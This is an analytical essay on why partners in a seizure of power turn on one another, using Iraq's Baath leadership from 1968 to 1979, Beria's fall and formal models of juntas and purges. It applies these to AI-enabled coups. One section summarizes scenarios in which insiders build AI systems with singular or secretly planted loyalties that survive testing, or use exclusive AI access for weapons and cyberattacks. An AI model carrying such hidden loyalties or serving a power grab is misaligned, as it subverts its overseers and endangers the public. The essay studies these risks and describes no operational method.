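# Betrayal among partners after a seizure of power, from military juntas to shared control of AI

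## What happens between partners after they seize power

Several people usually carry out a coup d'état together, and the years after a successful one are often dangerous for them. They hold the chief offices of the new government, know how to overthrow it, and rely on promises that the others can break. Political scientists have studied quarrels among such partners in dozens of military and party dictatorships. More recently, some researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a handful of people could one day take over a state with the help of advanced AI systems. Those people would also have to deal with one another afterwards. In Iraq, such a partnership went from a coup with several leaders in 1968 to the rule of one man in 1979.

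### Iraq, 1968 to 1979

In the summer of 1968 Iraq's president was Abdul Rahman Arif, a general with little control over his own army. The Baath, an Arab nationalist and socialist party, had governed for nine months in 1963 and wanted to return to power. Its leading soldiers were Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, who had been prime minister in 1963, Salih Mahdi Ammash and Hardan al-Tikriti. To reach Arif they needed the help of the troops who guarded him, whose commander, Ibrahim al-Daud, did not belong to the party. *July 30*, an article in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat that draws on the testimony of Salah Omar al-Ali, then one of the party's leaders, describes how al-Bakr brought al-Daud into the plot. Al-Daud swore on the Quran to tell nobody, and above all not his friend Abdul Razzaq al-Nayif, the deputy head of military intelligence, but he told al-Nayif on 15 July.

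The next day, while the party leaders were settling the last details at al-Bakr's house, a messenger brought a note from al-Nayif, who knew of the operation and offered his help. He might expose them if they refused, so they wrote back that he would be prime minister if the coup succeeded. They also decided to get rid of him and al-Daud as soon as they could. The party's own history, *Revolutionary Iraq 1968-1973*, records that the leadership pretended to accept al-Nayif's offer and assigned some of its members to plan the removal of both men.

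Al-Ali's recollections differ somewhat from the party's history, which presents the betrayal as a plan carried out on schedule, though both accounts come from the winning side. Al-Ali said that after the coup he argued that removing al-Nayif would look like treachery, and his colleagues agreed to wait and see how the new prime minister behaved. A few days later, al-Bakr called an urgent meeting to say that al-Nayif was working against the party and recruiting officers, some of whom, unknown to him, were Baathists. In al-Ali's account, fear of what al-Nayif would do next also contributed to the betrayal.

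The coup itself took a few hours. Around 3 a.m. on 17 July the plotters took over the tank unit at the presidential palace, where an officer, Sadun Ghaydan, opened the gate to them. They fired shells over the palace until Arif gave himself up, and then sent him abroad. This was a regime-change coup, one that replaces the whole ruling group and not only the leader. The people behind it formed a seizure group, the small set of people who together take control of a state, and each was a partner to the rest. (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, use "seizure group" more widely and include the plotters' organized support, such as the rest of an army. For quarrels among the plotters themselves the narrow sense is more useful.)

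Accounts still differ on who led the coup, but not on its outcome. The CIA study *Iraq Under Baath Rule, 1968–1976* describes a coalition led by al-Bakr and al-Nayif. According to the US Library of Congress's Country Studies, al-Nayif and al-Daud acted independently of the Baath, which then outmanoeuvred them.

Al-Nayif became prime minister and al-Daud minister of defence, and only seven of the 26 members of the government were Baathists. Within a day of the coup, John Foster of the US National Security Council advised the White House in *The Iraqi Coup* that a counter-coup was conceivable. One came from inside the government thirteen days after the coup. The party leaders had planned a trip for al-Daud to inspect Iraqi troops in Jordan so that their men could seize him. They did so on 30 July and sent him to Spain. At 3 p.m. that day in Baghdad, al-Ali and a colleague named Saddam Hussein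 entered al-Bakr's office with rifles, found al-Nayif there after lunch, and demanded his surrender. An armoured brigade under Hammad Shihab had orders to surround the palace. Saddam warned al-Nayif not to signal to his guards and walked him to a car, and a plane took him to Morocco.

Power now lay with the Revolutionary Command Council, a junta (a committee, usually of officers, that rules after a coup). Its five members were the Baathist officers al-Bakr, Ammash, al-Tikriti, Shihab and Ghaydan. Al-Bakr was president, prime minister and commander-in-chief. Ammash became interior minister and al-Tikriti defence minister, and both were deputy prime ministers. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023), a statistical study of whom dictators remove after coups, classes these three men as the key plotters, meaning that they played a leading part in planning or carrying out the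 coup. Its summary of the case omits al-Nayif and al-Daud, and so leaves out the quickest betrayal.

The division of offices lasted a little over two years. In November 1969 Saddam and Ammash arranged for ten civilians to join the council, which reduced the officers' influence, and al-Bakr made Saddam its deputy chairman. According to the CIA study, al-Bakr, Saddam and Ammash at first stood together against al-Tikriti. Goldring and Matthews write that Saddam convinced al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting a coup. In October 1970 al-Bakr dismissed al-Tikriti and sent him into exile, and assassins killed him in Kuwait in 1971. Al-Bakr and Saddam next turned on Ammash, who lost all his government and party posts that same year and went to Moscow as ambassador. Both removals were purges, meaning that the leader or other members of the ruling group forced a member out, with or without violence.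 By helping to weaken the officers on the council and bring down al-Tikriti, Ammash had reduced the number of colleagues who might have supported him.

In June 1973 the head of public security, Nazim Kazzar, took Shihab and Ghaydan hostage in a failed bid for power that apparently included a plan to kill al-Bakr. Shihab died and Ghaydan was wounded. Kazzar was Saddam's appointee and close friend, and CIA analysts could not tell whether Saddam had engineered the attempt or was its target. Saddam gained from it either way, because over the following winter the government retired 250 officers and replaced them mostly with his supporters.

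That left al-Bakr, who was ill. By 1976 the CIA regarded Saddam as the real centre of power behind "the facade of joint rule", and expected an orderly succession when al-Bakr died or retired. *Ṣaddām Ḥusayn's Route to the Top in Iraq, 1976–1980* (Sorby, 2021) traces how Saddam stripped the presidency of its power while al-Bakr still held it. He built up the party militia under a loyal commander. In January 1977 he enlarged the party's Regional Command, its top policy-making body, and filled it with clients. That September he took control of oil policy, and with it the state's main source of money. In October his brother-in-law Adnan Khayrallah became defence minister, a post al-Bakr had held himself, and al-Bakr lost his influence in the army.

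Al-Bakr may have tried to fight back. In October 1978 he offered to merge Iraq with Syria, in a union that he and the Syrian president would have led, with no comparable place for Saddam. The project had failed by June 1979. On 11 July the council met in secret and al-Bakr named Saddam as his successor. On 16 July al-Bakr announced on television that he was resigning for health reasons. Sorby reports that Khayrallah and his father had urged al-Bakr to step down "in the interest of the tribe".

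Six days later Saddam assembled the party's leaders, had the session filmed, and announced that he had found a Syrian-backed conspiracy among them. One council member, who had objected to al-Bakr's resignation, confessed to it and named 68 others, who left the hall under arrest one at a time as they were named. A party tribunal condemned 22 men to death, including five council members, and Saddam's government armed other party members and had them take part in the executions. From then on Iraq was under personal rule, meaning that no colleague could remove or restrain its leader.

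Saddam, who ended up ruling alone, had not been a leading figure in the coup. Goldring and Matthews do not count him as a key plotter, because he commanded no significant forces and played only a small supporting role. Al-Ali remembered him that night as one more party member in uniform with a rifle, who followed orders and did not control decisions. But Country Studies calls him a key leader behind the scenes, and the CIA study says he helped plan the coup, though to an unknown extent. None of these sources records him holding an office in July 1968 comparable to those of the three generals. His rise began afterwards, through the party's military bureau, whose members included the commanders of the Baghdad garrison and the Republican Guard, and through the security services, so a partner who watched only the other generals would have missed it.

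### Seizing power with an AI system

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable AI systems of its day. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the system responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run as many copies of the system at once as the chips allow, and can train it further to change its behavior. Control of a developer's best system therefore depends on who can reach the weights, who controls the chips, and whose instructions the system follows. Insiders are people with authority over such systems or privileged access to them, such as a chief executive, some engineers and security staff, and perhaps an official who oversees the project for a government.

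*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, describes how a small group could seize control of a state using AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. A leader might give an AI workforce a singular loyalty, openly building it to obey one person or a small group, and then no longer depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. The head of an AI developer might plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person's interests, which survives testing and takes effect once an army has deployed the system. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to design weapons or break into military networks. For the partners, much then depends on whether one of them can gain sole command, meaning that the system obeys that person and the others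 can neither instruct it nor stop it. The alternative is joint control, under which the system acts on important matters only with the consent of several people.

### The argument that such an attempt defeats itself

The Iraqi case and Forethought's scenarios together suggest an argument that anyone whose help the plot needs should be able to foresee what the other plotters will do to him.

1. A seizure of power needs partners. "No dictator seizes power alone", Goldring and Matthews write, since somebody has to capture the incumbent and somebody has to take the broadcasting stations. In Baghdad somebody had to open the palace gate.
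2. Success turns partners into threats. A person who has helped to overthrow one ruler has shown a willingness to overthrow rulers, and those who did most in the coup have the strongest claim to a share of what it won.
3. Nothing enforces their bargain. Geddes and colleagues point out that dictatorships have no third party to enforce political rules. The partners thus face a commitment problem, the inability to make a believable promise because nothing will punish its breach later.
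4. Most partners therefore end badly. They lose their offices, and some lose their liberty or their lives.
5. Whoever commands a powerful AI needs partners even less. Al-Bakr could dismiss a general but he still needed generals. A coup leader with loyal AI systems could, in Forethought's account, replace all the humans around him, "including their closest allies".
6. So a prudent insider would not join, and without insiders the attempt does not happen.

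Each step of the argument can fail separately. Forethought allows that a single person might stage an AI-enabled coup, and a lone plotter has no partners to fear or frighten off. This creates some tension in the argument, because an AI capable enough to make partners dispensable after a seizure may also make them dispensable before it. A ruler who does have partners may still have reason to keep them. Goldring and Matthews argue that purging the men who run the army and the security forces exposes a dictator to uprisings and foreign enemies.

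Some bargains can be enforced without a court. Geddes and colleagues observe that where arms and men are spread across many officers, those officers can credibly threaten to oust a dictator who stops consulting them. One case with a notorious ending cannot show how many partners end badly, which requires a count across cases. Outcomes were mixed even in Iraq, where Ghaydan, who opened the gate in 1968, lost the interior ministry in 1974 but stayed in the cabinet until 1982. Sole command of an AI system depends on technical and organizational arrangements that may differ between developers.

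A high risk of betrayal is not enough to deter a prudent insider from joining. He must also see the risk, think it worse than the consequences of refusing, and doubt that he will be the one who betrays the others. Al-Nayif was not naive, yet he volunteered for a plot whose leaders had tried to keep him out.

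## Why partners cannot bind themselves to share power

The Baath leaders gave al-Nayif their promise in writing, but he was prime minister of Iraq for only thirteen days. By then his partners had enough soldiers to remove him, and no court or parliament in Baghdad could make them keep their word.

Business partners can trust each other's promises enough to put money into a firm because they know they can sue if they fall out. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, regard the lack of such enforcement as an essential difference between dictatorship and democracy. Independent high courts and similar institutions let democratic politicians commit themselves, but dictators and their colleagues cannot rely on such institutions and, in the extreme case, can make no commitments at all.

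This is the commitment problem, and good intentions do not solve it. A general may be sincere when he promises his partners a share of power in return for their troops, but he may need those troops less when the time comes to keep his promise. His partners can foresee this before they join him.

They cannot reassure him either. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that dictators who cannot commit to sparing their "loyal friends" are in permanent danger of overthrow. If loyalty does not keep a minister safe, he has less reason to stay loyal. A ruler who understands this has a reason to strike early, which gives his ministers a further reason to plot. Something like this happened in Baghdad, where the party planned to remove al-Nayif while he, by al-Ali's account, was recruiting officers against it.

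### Tullock's shrinking junta

The economist Gordon Tullock wrote in *Autocracy* (1987), "Empirically the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man." *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) sets out his reasoning before disputing it. In Tullock's account, from time to time one member of a junta builds up more power than the rest and bids for supremacy. If he succeeds, he rules alone, and if he fails, his colleagues get rid of him. Either way the junta shrinks, so repeated bids eventually leave one man.

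Iraq roughly fits this process, because a council of five officers in 1968 had given way to one ruler by 1979. But the council also grew in between, when Saddam and Ammash brought in ten civilians, and Tullock's process does not account for new members. A more serious gap is that the members in Tullock's process expel each upstart as he appears without considering what will happen to them once he is gone. Acemoglu and his co-authors built a mathematical model to address that question and reached the opposite conclusion.

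### A junta whose members look ahead

Acemoglu and colleagues assign each member of a junta a level of power, which can be thought of as the number of guns he commands. In each period, the members take turns proposing who should belong to the ruling group from then on. They vote on each proposal one after another, with votes weighted by power. A proposal passes if its supporters hold more than half of the current group's total power. Anyone it leaves out loses his vote. The remaining members may readmit him later, but the examples have the same outcome if they kill him instead.

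In each period, the ruling group divides a fixed prize among its members in proportion to their power. A man with power 3 receives a quarter of the prize if the group's total power is 12 and three sevenths if it is 7. Everybody therefore wants to belong to the group and wants its other members to have as little power as possible. Every change of membership slightly reduces each member's payoff. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the survivors of one expulsion are free to vote for another. They all know this, and they care about later periods nearly as much as about the present one.

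Solving the model starts with the smallest groups. One man alone is safe, since nobody is left to expel him. A pair is unsafe unless the two are equally powerful. If their powers are 4 and 5, the stronger holds more than half of the total and expels the weaker.

Now suppose a junta has three members, called Three, Four and Five after the power each holds. None of them holds more than half of the total of 12, but any two together do. If Four invited Three to help expel Five, Three's share of the prize would rise at first, but he would then be alone with Four, who is stronger and would expel him next, so he would refuse. For the same reason, Three would refuse to join Five against Four, and Four would refuse to join Five against Three. The junta lasts, although none of its members trusts the others, because the weaker man in any pair would be expelled next, and the first expulsion fails without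 his vote.

A group like this is a self-enforcing coalition, a ruling group in which no subgroup is both able and willing to expel the rest. The definition refers to itself, because a subgroup is willing to act only if it would itself be self-enforcing. It can still be applied, because one can work out which pairs are self-enforcing, then which groups of three, and so on. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), an earlier paper by the same economists, states the general principle that a coalition holds together "precisely by the failure of its winning sub-coalitions to be self-enforcing".

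Three does not need much patience to stay loyal to the trio. While it lasts, he collects a quarter of the prize every period. If he joined Four, he would collect three sevenths, about 43 per cent, for one period and then nothing. Even if he values each period only half as much as the one before it, the endless quarters are worth half a prize to him today, which is still more than three sevenths. He prefers betrayal only if he values each period less than five twelfths as much as the one before it.

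If the members are very short-sighted, the trio collapses and Tullock is right. Three and Four expel Five, because they have the least total power of any pair, which gives each of them the largest immediate share. Four, who began with the middle amount of power, then expels Three and rules alone.

Even a careful planner may act short-sightedly if he expects a rival coup to overthrow the whole junta within months. He has little future to protect, so he may as well take the larger share while it lasts. Partners therefore have little reason to rely on each other's foresight in the first weeks after a seizure of power, when nobody knows whether the new government will survive.

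### Too strong to keep, too weak to win

If a fourth member with power 7.5 joins the trio, the three weaker men expel him, because they hold 12 of the total 19.5 and know that they can live safely with one another afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues explain the expulsion by writing that no stable winning group includes the strongest man. This is a mistake, because a group with powers 3, 5 and 7.5 would be stable, since 3 and 5 together outweigh 7.5. Their result still holds, because the men with powers 3, 4 and 5 each get a larger share from their own group than from any stable group that includes the strongest man.

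Arming would not save him, because even if he raised his power to 11.5, the other three would still outweigh him and throw him out. He would do better to cut his power to 4.5, since he could then join Three and Four in throwing out Five. Tullock supposed that junta members build up their strength for the coming struggle, but in this example a member can gain by disarming. Acemoglu and colleagues add that under other distributions of power, being stronger helps.

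In this line-up, more power helps him once his power exceeds 12, because he then outweighs all the others combined and immediately rules alone, without needing anyone's vote. Foreseeing this doesn't help his colleagues, because no alliance among them can stop him. This case is relevant when one insider might gain sole command of a powerful AI system.

### Three, seven or fifteen

When members are nearly equal, so that numbers matter more than differences in power, the model predicts that a group stops shrinking only at certain sizes. A group of three is stable for the reason already given. A group of four shrinks because any three members hold a clear majority and know that their smaller group will be stable. Groups of five or six also shrink, because some three members still have more than half the power. A group of seven is stable because three members are no longer a majority, and a majority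 of four, five or six would itself break up later, so the members likely to be removed then refuse to join it. Each stable size is one more than twice the previous one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) also describes what happens when the members are exactly equal in power. In a pair, neither member has more than half the power, so neither can expel the other. Two members of a trio can therefore expel the third without fear of being expelled next.

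| Members at the start | Final size if nearly equal | Final size if exactly equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 15 | 15 | 8 |

A difference in strength too small for anyone to notice thus decides whether a third partner is safe, so the exact group sizes are hard to take seriously as forecasts. Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless predicted in 2006 that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. Research in a different setting gives some support to the idea that three is special. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) studies voters who use a voting rule to decide whether to replace that same rule. Under cautious assumptions about the voters, dictatorship and majority rule by three people both remain in place. So does a near-dictatorship in which one person can change things only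 with the agreement of at least one other.

Egorov and Sonin cite research on African governments that found large ruling coalitions, with ethnic groups represented roughly in proportion to their size. This supports the broader claim that ruling groups need not shrink to one member. It does not test the model's numbers, because the units are whole ethnic groups rather than a handful of men who planned a coup together.

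### What changes when the excluded keep a vote

In a parliament, a party that leaves the government still votes. Acemoglu and colleagues represent this by changing one rule of their model, so that a proposal needs more than half of everyone's power, including the power of those outside the ruling group.

Take powers 3, 4 and 5 again. Three and Four can now form a government by themselves, with 7 votes of 12. If Four later tries to drop Three, Three and Five both vote against him, and he loses with 4 votes of 12. Five's motive in the model is weak, since he only wants to avoid the small loss another change would bring him. In a real parliament he would have a stronger one, because Three could offer him a place in a new government. Under junta rules Five would have lost his vote when he lost his place, and Four's 4 votes of 7 would have been enough to drop Three.

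The junta keeps all three men in power while the democracy governs with two, a result the paper calls somewhat paradoxical. It also notes that many dictatorships draw their rulers from a narrower circle to begin with. A minority partner is safer if the colleagues his allies have already discarded still have some power, since he can turn to them if his allies try to discard him too. The Iraqi Baathists sent their discarded partners abroad, which put possible allies out of reach of the next man in danger.

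### Stalin's Politburo and the fall of Beria

Acemoglu and his co-authors used the Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, as their main historical illustration. In the published version of their 2006 paper, they counted 40 men who joined it between 1919 and 1952. Only 12 of them outlived the period. The Politburo itself decided on the execution of 17 of the others, and members who voted for a colleague's death almost certainly knew that they could be executed later too.

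The model represents the committee as five members with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. In Egorov and Sonin's retelling, Stalin has 20, the police chief Lavrentii Beria has 10, and Nikita Khrushchev, Georgii Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin have 3, 4 and 5. This group is stable. The other four have 22 together, so Stalin needs an ally to expel anyone. But nobody can safely be that ally, because Stalin would outweigh everyone else combined in any smaller group that included him. The four could unite to expel Stalin, but Beria would not agree, because the other three, with 12 against his 10, would expel him next. If any one of the four died, Stalin would be stronger than the rest combined. When Stalin died in March 1953, Beria became vulnerable to the other three.

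Beria did fall within four months. Part of Joseph Torigian's account in *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, which draws on archives and memoirs, fits the model well. Beria ran the political police and the atomic bomb programme, held files that could ruin his colleagues, and had armed men of his own. He also tried to be liked. The day after Stalin's funeral he freed the wife of Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, from prison, and according to Khrushchev he suggested that the government build country houses for the leaders. He proposed popular reforms that most of his colleagues agreed with. Torigian finds that the reforms' popularity hurt Beria because the others feared it would make him too powerful, and that command of the police was both his greatest strength and his greatest weakness. In the model, too, he would have had to become weaker, and kindness would not have helped him.

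Some of Beria's colleagues seem to have wanted only to demote him. The draft of Malenkov's speech for the decisive meeting, on 26 June, proposed only to remove him as deputy premier and put him in charge of the oil industry. Lazar Kaganovich, another colleague, later said that he had suggested weakening Beria without removing him. But they had to raise the demotion in front of Beria, and Khrushchev feared that Beria would have his guards arrest them as soon as they did. The plotters therefore had to overpower him first, and after that they had little reason to stop at a demotion.

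The meeting was little like a weighted vote. In his memoirs Khrushchev claimed that there was no formal vote, and that a nervous Malenkov pressed a hidden button to call in army officers, who seized Beria. But Khrushchev told an adviser that he had raised his own hand first and everyone else had followed. Several members jumped from their seats when the officers came in, so they had probably not known what the others had arranged. The plotters then kept Beria away from the Central Committee, the larger party body that had the right to decide such matters. Party rules entitled him to attend, and he could have contested the charges there and accused the men who had brought them. In the model's sense, they had taken away his vote, and a court condemned him to death.

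### How well power fits into a number

The arithmetic of Beria's fall assumes that three politicians with powers of 3, 4 and 5 have a combined power of 12. But Malenkov told the Central Committee in 1957 that before the army came in, he and Khrushchev "were without power or means in this regard". Marshal Georgy Zhukov and General Kirill Moskalenko made the arrest, and Moskalenko stationed two tank divisions in Moscow. One marshal had already refused to take part. If Zhukov and Moskalenko had also refused, the three politicians would perhaps have had no power against Beria's police. The politicians contributed political cover. Torigian notes that the army did not take the initiative, and that the backing of senior leaders made an illegal arrest look like an order. The soldiers and politicians were much more powerful together than apart, so adding up their individual powers understates what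 they could do together.

The partners also did not know how strong each of them was. Malenkov and Khrushchev avoided talking at Malenkov's home for fear of listening devices, though it later turned out that nobody had been listening. Khrushchev told others that Beria was preparing a coup, but Torigian finds no reliable evidence that he was. "Foolishness, but we believed it", Molotov said later. Khrushchev also recalled that Kaganovich would not commit himself until he heard who else was in the plot, which Kaganovich denied. A man who recruits his colleagues one at a time can exaggerate how many have already agreed, and if they believe him, enough may join to make his claim true. In the model, by contrast, everyone knows the numbers and watches the votes. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast it with a model by Svolik in which a dictator can gather power partly unobserved, which can lead to personal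 rule.

Even the ranking of the three survivors is doubtful. Egorov and Sonin rank Bulganin above Malenkov, yet Malenkov was premier, and nearly all the plotters worried most about where he stood. Raising Stalin's number from 20 to 23 would make him an absolute ruler. Egorov and Sonin cite historians who think that even he had to build temporary coalitions in his last decade. But 23 seems to fit Torigian's account of October 1952 better. In that account, Stalin attacked Molotov in front of stunned colleagues and announced a new leadership whose members he had chosen by means they could not guess.

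The assumption that power stays fixed causes the most trouble, because it leaves out what happens to the expelled man's share. In Egorov and Sonin's version, the survivors divide it in proportion to the power they already have, so their ranking doesn't change. But usually one particular person takes over the troops and files. Suppose Three and Four expel Five, and one of them takes over Five's guns. Three would then have 8 against 4, or Four would have 9 against 3. If each man expects to be the heir, both will vote for the expulsion, and the fear that kept the trio together disappears. In Iraq, mostly Saddam's supporters replaced the officers who were retired after the failed bid for power of 1973. The Soviet leaders seem to have seen this danger. After Beria was gone, they cut back the political police and placed it under closer party control so that none of them could simply inherit it.

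Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin did not manage to preserve the balance of power among themselves, although under the model they should have been a stable trio. Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955 and Bulganin lost it in 1958. Khrushchev, the weakest in the example, prevailed.

The model also requires partners to think far ahead. *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* tested it in a laboratory, where one player at a time proposed a coalition and the others voted. A proposal passed if its supporters held more than half of the current group's power, and play continued among the members of the new coalition. As players gained experience, they came closer to the far-sighted behaviour that the model predicts. Members of a real junta may get only one try, and mistakes have worse consequences for them.

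The model also assumes, in order to reach a single answer, that members respond only to the present state of the group and not to what anyone did before. Egorov and Sonin explain that if patient players can also respond to the past, almost any outcome is possible, including bargains that hold because the others would punish whoever broke them. Real partners do remember the past, as Zhukov did when he said that he had arrested Beria gladly because Beria had once wanted to arrest him.

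Iraq shows how much these simplifications matter. Apart from the lesser members of the council, four men mattered in 1970, and three of them, al-Bakr, Saddam and Ammash, combined against al-Tikriti. The model predicts this for four near-equals, but it also predicts that the remaining three would stay together and that a pair would break up at once. Instead al-Bakr and Saddam removed Ammash within about a year, and their own partnership lasted until 1979. Al-Bakr was the weaker of the two by 1979, and the model predicts that the weaker man would have refused to turn on Ammash. But in 1971 al-Bakr was president and commander-in-chief, and if he thought himself the stronger, he may have been right.

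## When one partner can move against the others

A leader who starts to push his partners out gives them a reason to overthrow him while they still can. Coups removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, according to a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik that Koga (2013) reproduces in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*.

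Even so, partners often watch a colleague lose his post and do nothing. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, argues that this is because they cannot be sure what the leader is doing. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that they can see what he is doing, but that he purges colleagues when the others are too weak to respond. (Jun Koga and Jun Sudduth are the same person, and the 2013 dissertation contains an early version of the argument.) Neither explanation fits the weighted-voting model of the junta, which assumes that everyone's power is visible and constant.

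### Power taken in unclear steps

In Svolik's model, a dictator shares power with a ruling coalition, and only the coalition's threat of a coup makes him keep to that arrangement. His position gives him chances to take more than his share, for instance by putting clients in key posts or using state money to build a private following. Each such step moves some power from his colleagues to him.

The leader's partners see only signs that he is taking more power. A new garrison commander may be the leader's client or simply the best officer available. If the partners could recognize every such step, they would threaten to rebel at the first one, and he would not take it. Plotters may be killed if a coup fails, so the partners hesitate to rebel on a suspicion. They cannot ignore every suspicion either, because a leader who knew that they would never rebel would take everything. Some of his steps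 therefore succeed and others provoke a coup.

Each successful step adds to the leader's power. In a contested dictatorship, his colleagues can still credibly threaten to remove him. In an established dictatorship, or personal rule, he has so much power that a coup would almost certainly fail, so his colleagues tolerate further steps even when they are certain he is taking them. Koga points out that power can't shift back to the colleagues in the model, because only the leader's actions change the balance, and always in his favour.

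Suppose a leader must take five steps to become irremovable, and each carries a one in five chance of ending in his overthrow. About a third of leaders would complete all five, since 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33. The rest would be overthrown along the way, many of them early, while those who succeeded could stay in power for decades. This is how Svolik's theory explains why some dictators last so much longer than others. Because the famous survivors are the ones who succeeded, their careers make these steps look safer than they were.

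Svolik's later book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), uses Stalin as an example. Stalin began as "an obscure associate of more radiant revolutionaries", a phrase the book takes from the historian Ronald Suny. He gradually defeated his rivals in the leadership and then brought the main Soviet institutions under his personal authority.

Sudduth objects that leaders seldom hide their purges. Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle, Jang Song-thaek, at a party meeting in 2013, and Saddam Hussein used to announce the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues. Leaders publicize purges to frighten anyone else who might be disloyal. Koga adds that an established dictator's freedom to purge explains only how a leader already too strong to remove becomes stronger.

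The objection is fair about dismissals, but a colleague can see an act and still misjudge it. Saddam gained power openly in 1977, but al-Bakr could not be certain whether his deputy was strengthening the government or preparing to take it from him. By the time of the arrests in July 1979, Saddam's intentions were clear, but his colleagues could do very little.

### A purge that colleagues can see

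Sudduth's model assumes that nothing is hidden. A leader faces a group of colleagues who command armed force, and the game lasts two periods. It uses six quantities:

- p1 is the chance that a coup by the colleagues would succeed in the first period.
- p2 is the chance that a coup would succeed in the second period if the leader purged nobody.
- c is the leader's purge effort, which can be zero or any positive number. It cuts the colleagues' chance in the second period from p2 to p2/(1 + c).
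- k is the cost to the leader of carrying out a purge, whatever its size.
- π is what the winner of a coup receives. (It has nothing to do with circles.) It is less than 1, the value of the undamaged prize, because fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over.
- x is the share of the undamaged prize that the leader offers his colleagues in the second period.

The leader first chooses c. His colleagues see his choice and either rebel at once or wait. If they rebel, the winning side gets π, the losing side gets nothing, and the game ends. If they wait, the purge takes effect, the leader offers them x, and they either accept it or rebel with whatever chance of winning they have left.

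The game can be solved backwards from the second period, when a coup is worth π × p2/(1 + c) to the colleagues on average. The leader offers them exactly that much, and they accept. In the first period a coup is worth π × p1, so they will wait as long as their later chance, p2/(1 + c), is at least as good as their present one, p1. The largest purge they will tolerate is therefore c = p2/p1 − 1. A purge of this size reduces what the leader must pay them from π × p2 to π × p1, so he chooses it if its cost, k, is no more than π × (p2 − p1).

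If colleagues have a 0.2 chance of success now and would have a 0.5 chance later, and π is 0.8, the purge effort is 0.5/0.2 − 1, or 1.5. This lowers their later chance to 0.5/2.5, or 0.2, and their share of the prize from 0.40 to 0.16. The leader gains from the purge if the effort itself reduces his payoff by less than 0.24. An effort of 2 would lower their later chance to one in six and their share to about 0.13. They would then rebel in the first period, because a coup at that point is worth 0.16 to them.

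The purge thus exactly cancels the recovery the colleagues were hoping for. They do not become weaker than they already are, but they lose the chance to become stronger. How much the leader can take depends on how far their strength has temporarily fallen:

| Coup chance now | Later chance without a purge | Purge effort | Later chance with the purge | Colleagues' share without a purge | Colleagues' share with the purge |
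|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The ratio between the two chances matters, not just the gap. Koga concludes that the same temporary dip is therefore more useful to a leader who was already fairly safe. If the colleagues' chance drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the leader can justify an effort of only 0.25, but if it drops from 0.2 to 0.1, he can justify an effort of 1.

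When colleagues are strong now and expect to be weak later, the leader does not purge them and they rebel. With the first two numbers reversed, a coup today is worth 0.40 to them and waiting is worth 0.16. The leader cannot reassure them by promising more, because of the commitment problem. Sudduth accepts that the leader might buy them off in the first period, but earlier research on bargaining found that such deals fail when power shifts far and fast.

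The model predicts that leaders purge when the danger of a coup is low. Many scholars had assumed the reverse, reasoning that a dictator who fears a coup has the most need to remove strong officers. Sudduth replies that such a dictator also has the most to fear from the officers' reaction.

The model treats the colleagues as one player who weighs the whole group's future, which limits how well it describes partners whose interests differ. The man who loses his post has no share in that future and gains nothing by waiting, so he may act even with a poor chance of success. A colleague who expects to get the vacant post may welcome the purge, as Ammash seems to have done when al-Tikriti fell.

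The other simplification is that failed plotters get nothing but suffer no further loss. If they also lose something worth more than 0.2 to them, such as their lives, then a coup with a one in five chance of success has a negative expected value in the worked example, so the colleagues will accept a purge of any size. Severe punishment would therefore let a leader use a brief weakness among his colleagues to weaken them permanently.

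### Why a successful coup weakens the next one

According to Sudduth, a new leader's colleagues are likely to be weak just after a coup has brought him to power. An officer who is thinking of joining a plot has to guess how many others will join, because a plot with too few supporters fails. He can't ask them, since everyone has reason to hide disloyal thoughts from a dictator. A successful coup gives him some evidence that enough armed men were willing to back the new leader, or at least not to stop him, so an undecided officer concludes that this is a bad time to oppose him. Sudduth borrows the idea from research on street protest, where people are more likely to join if the last turnout was large than if it was small.

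Evidence that officers support a new ruler goes out of date. They may have agreed only on removing the old one, and after a few years nobody can assume that their support has lasted. Koga gives the example of Oswaldo López Arellano, who seized power in Honduras in 1972. Corruption scandals cost him the trust of the officers who had backed him, and in April 1975 they overthrew him. Their leader, Juan Alberto Melgar Castro, had been his interior minister and then his commander-in-chief. A new ruler who expects this has a reason to remove possible rivals early, while the coup still discourages resistance, a period Sudduth calls a window of opportunity.

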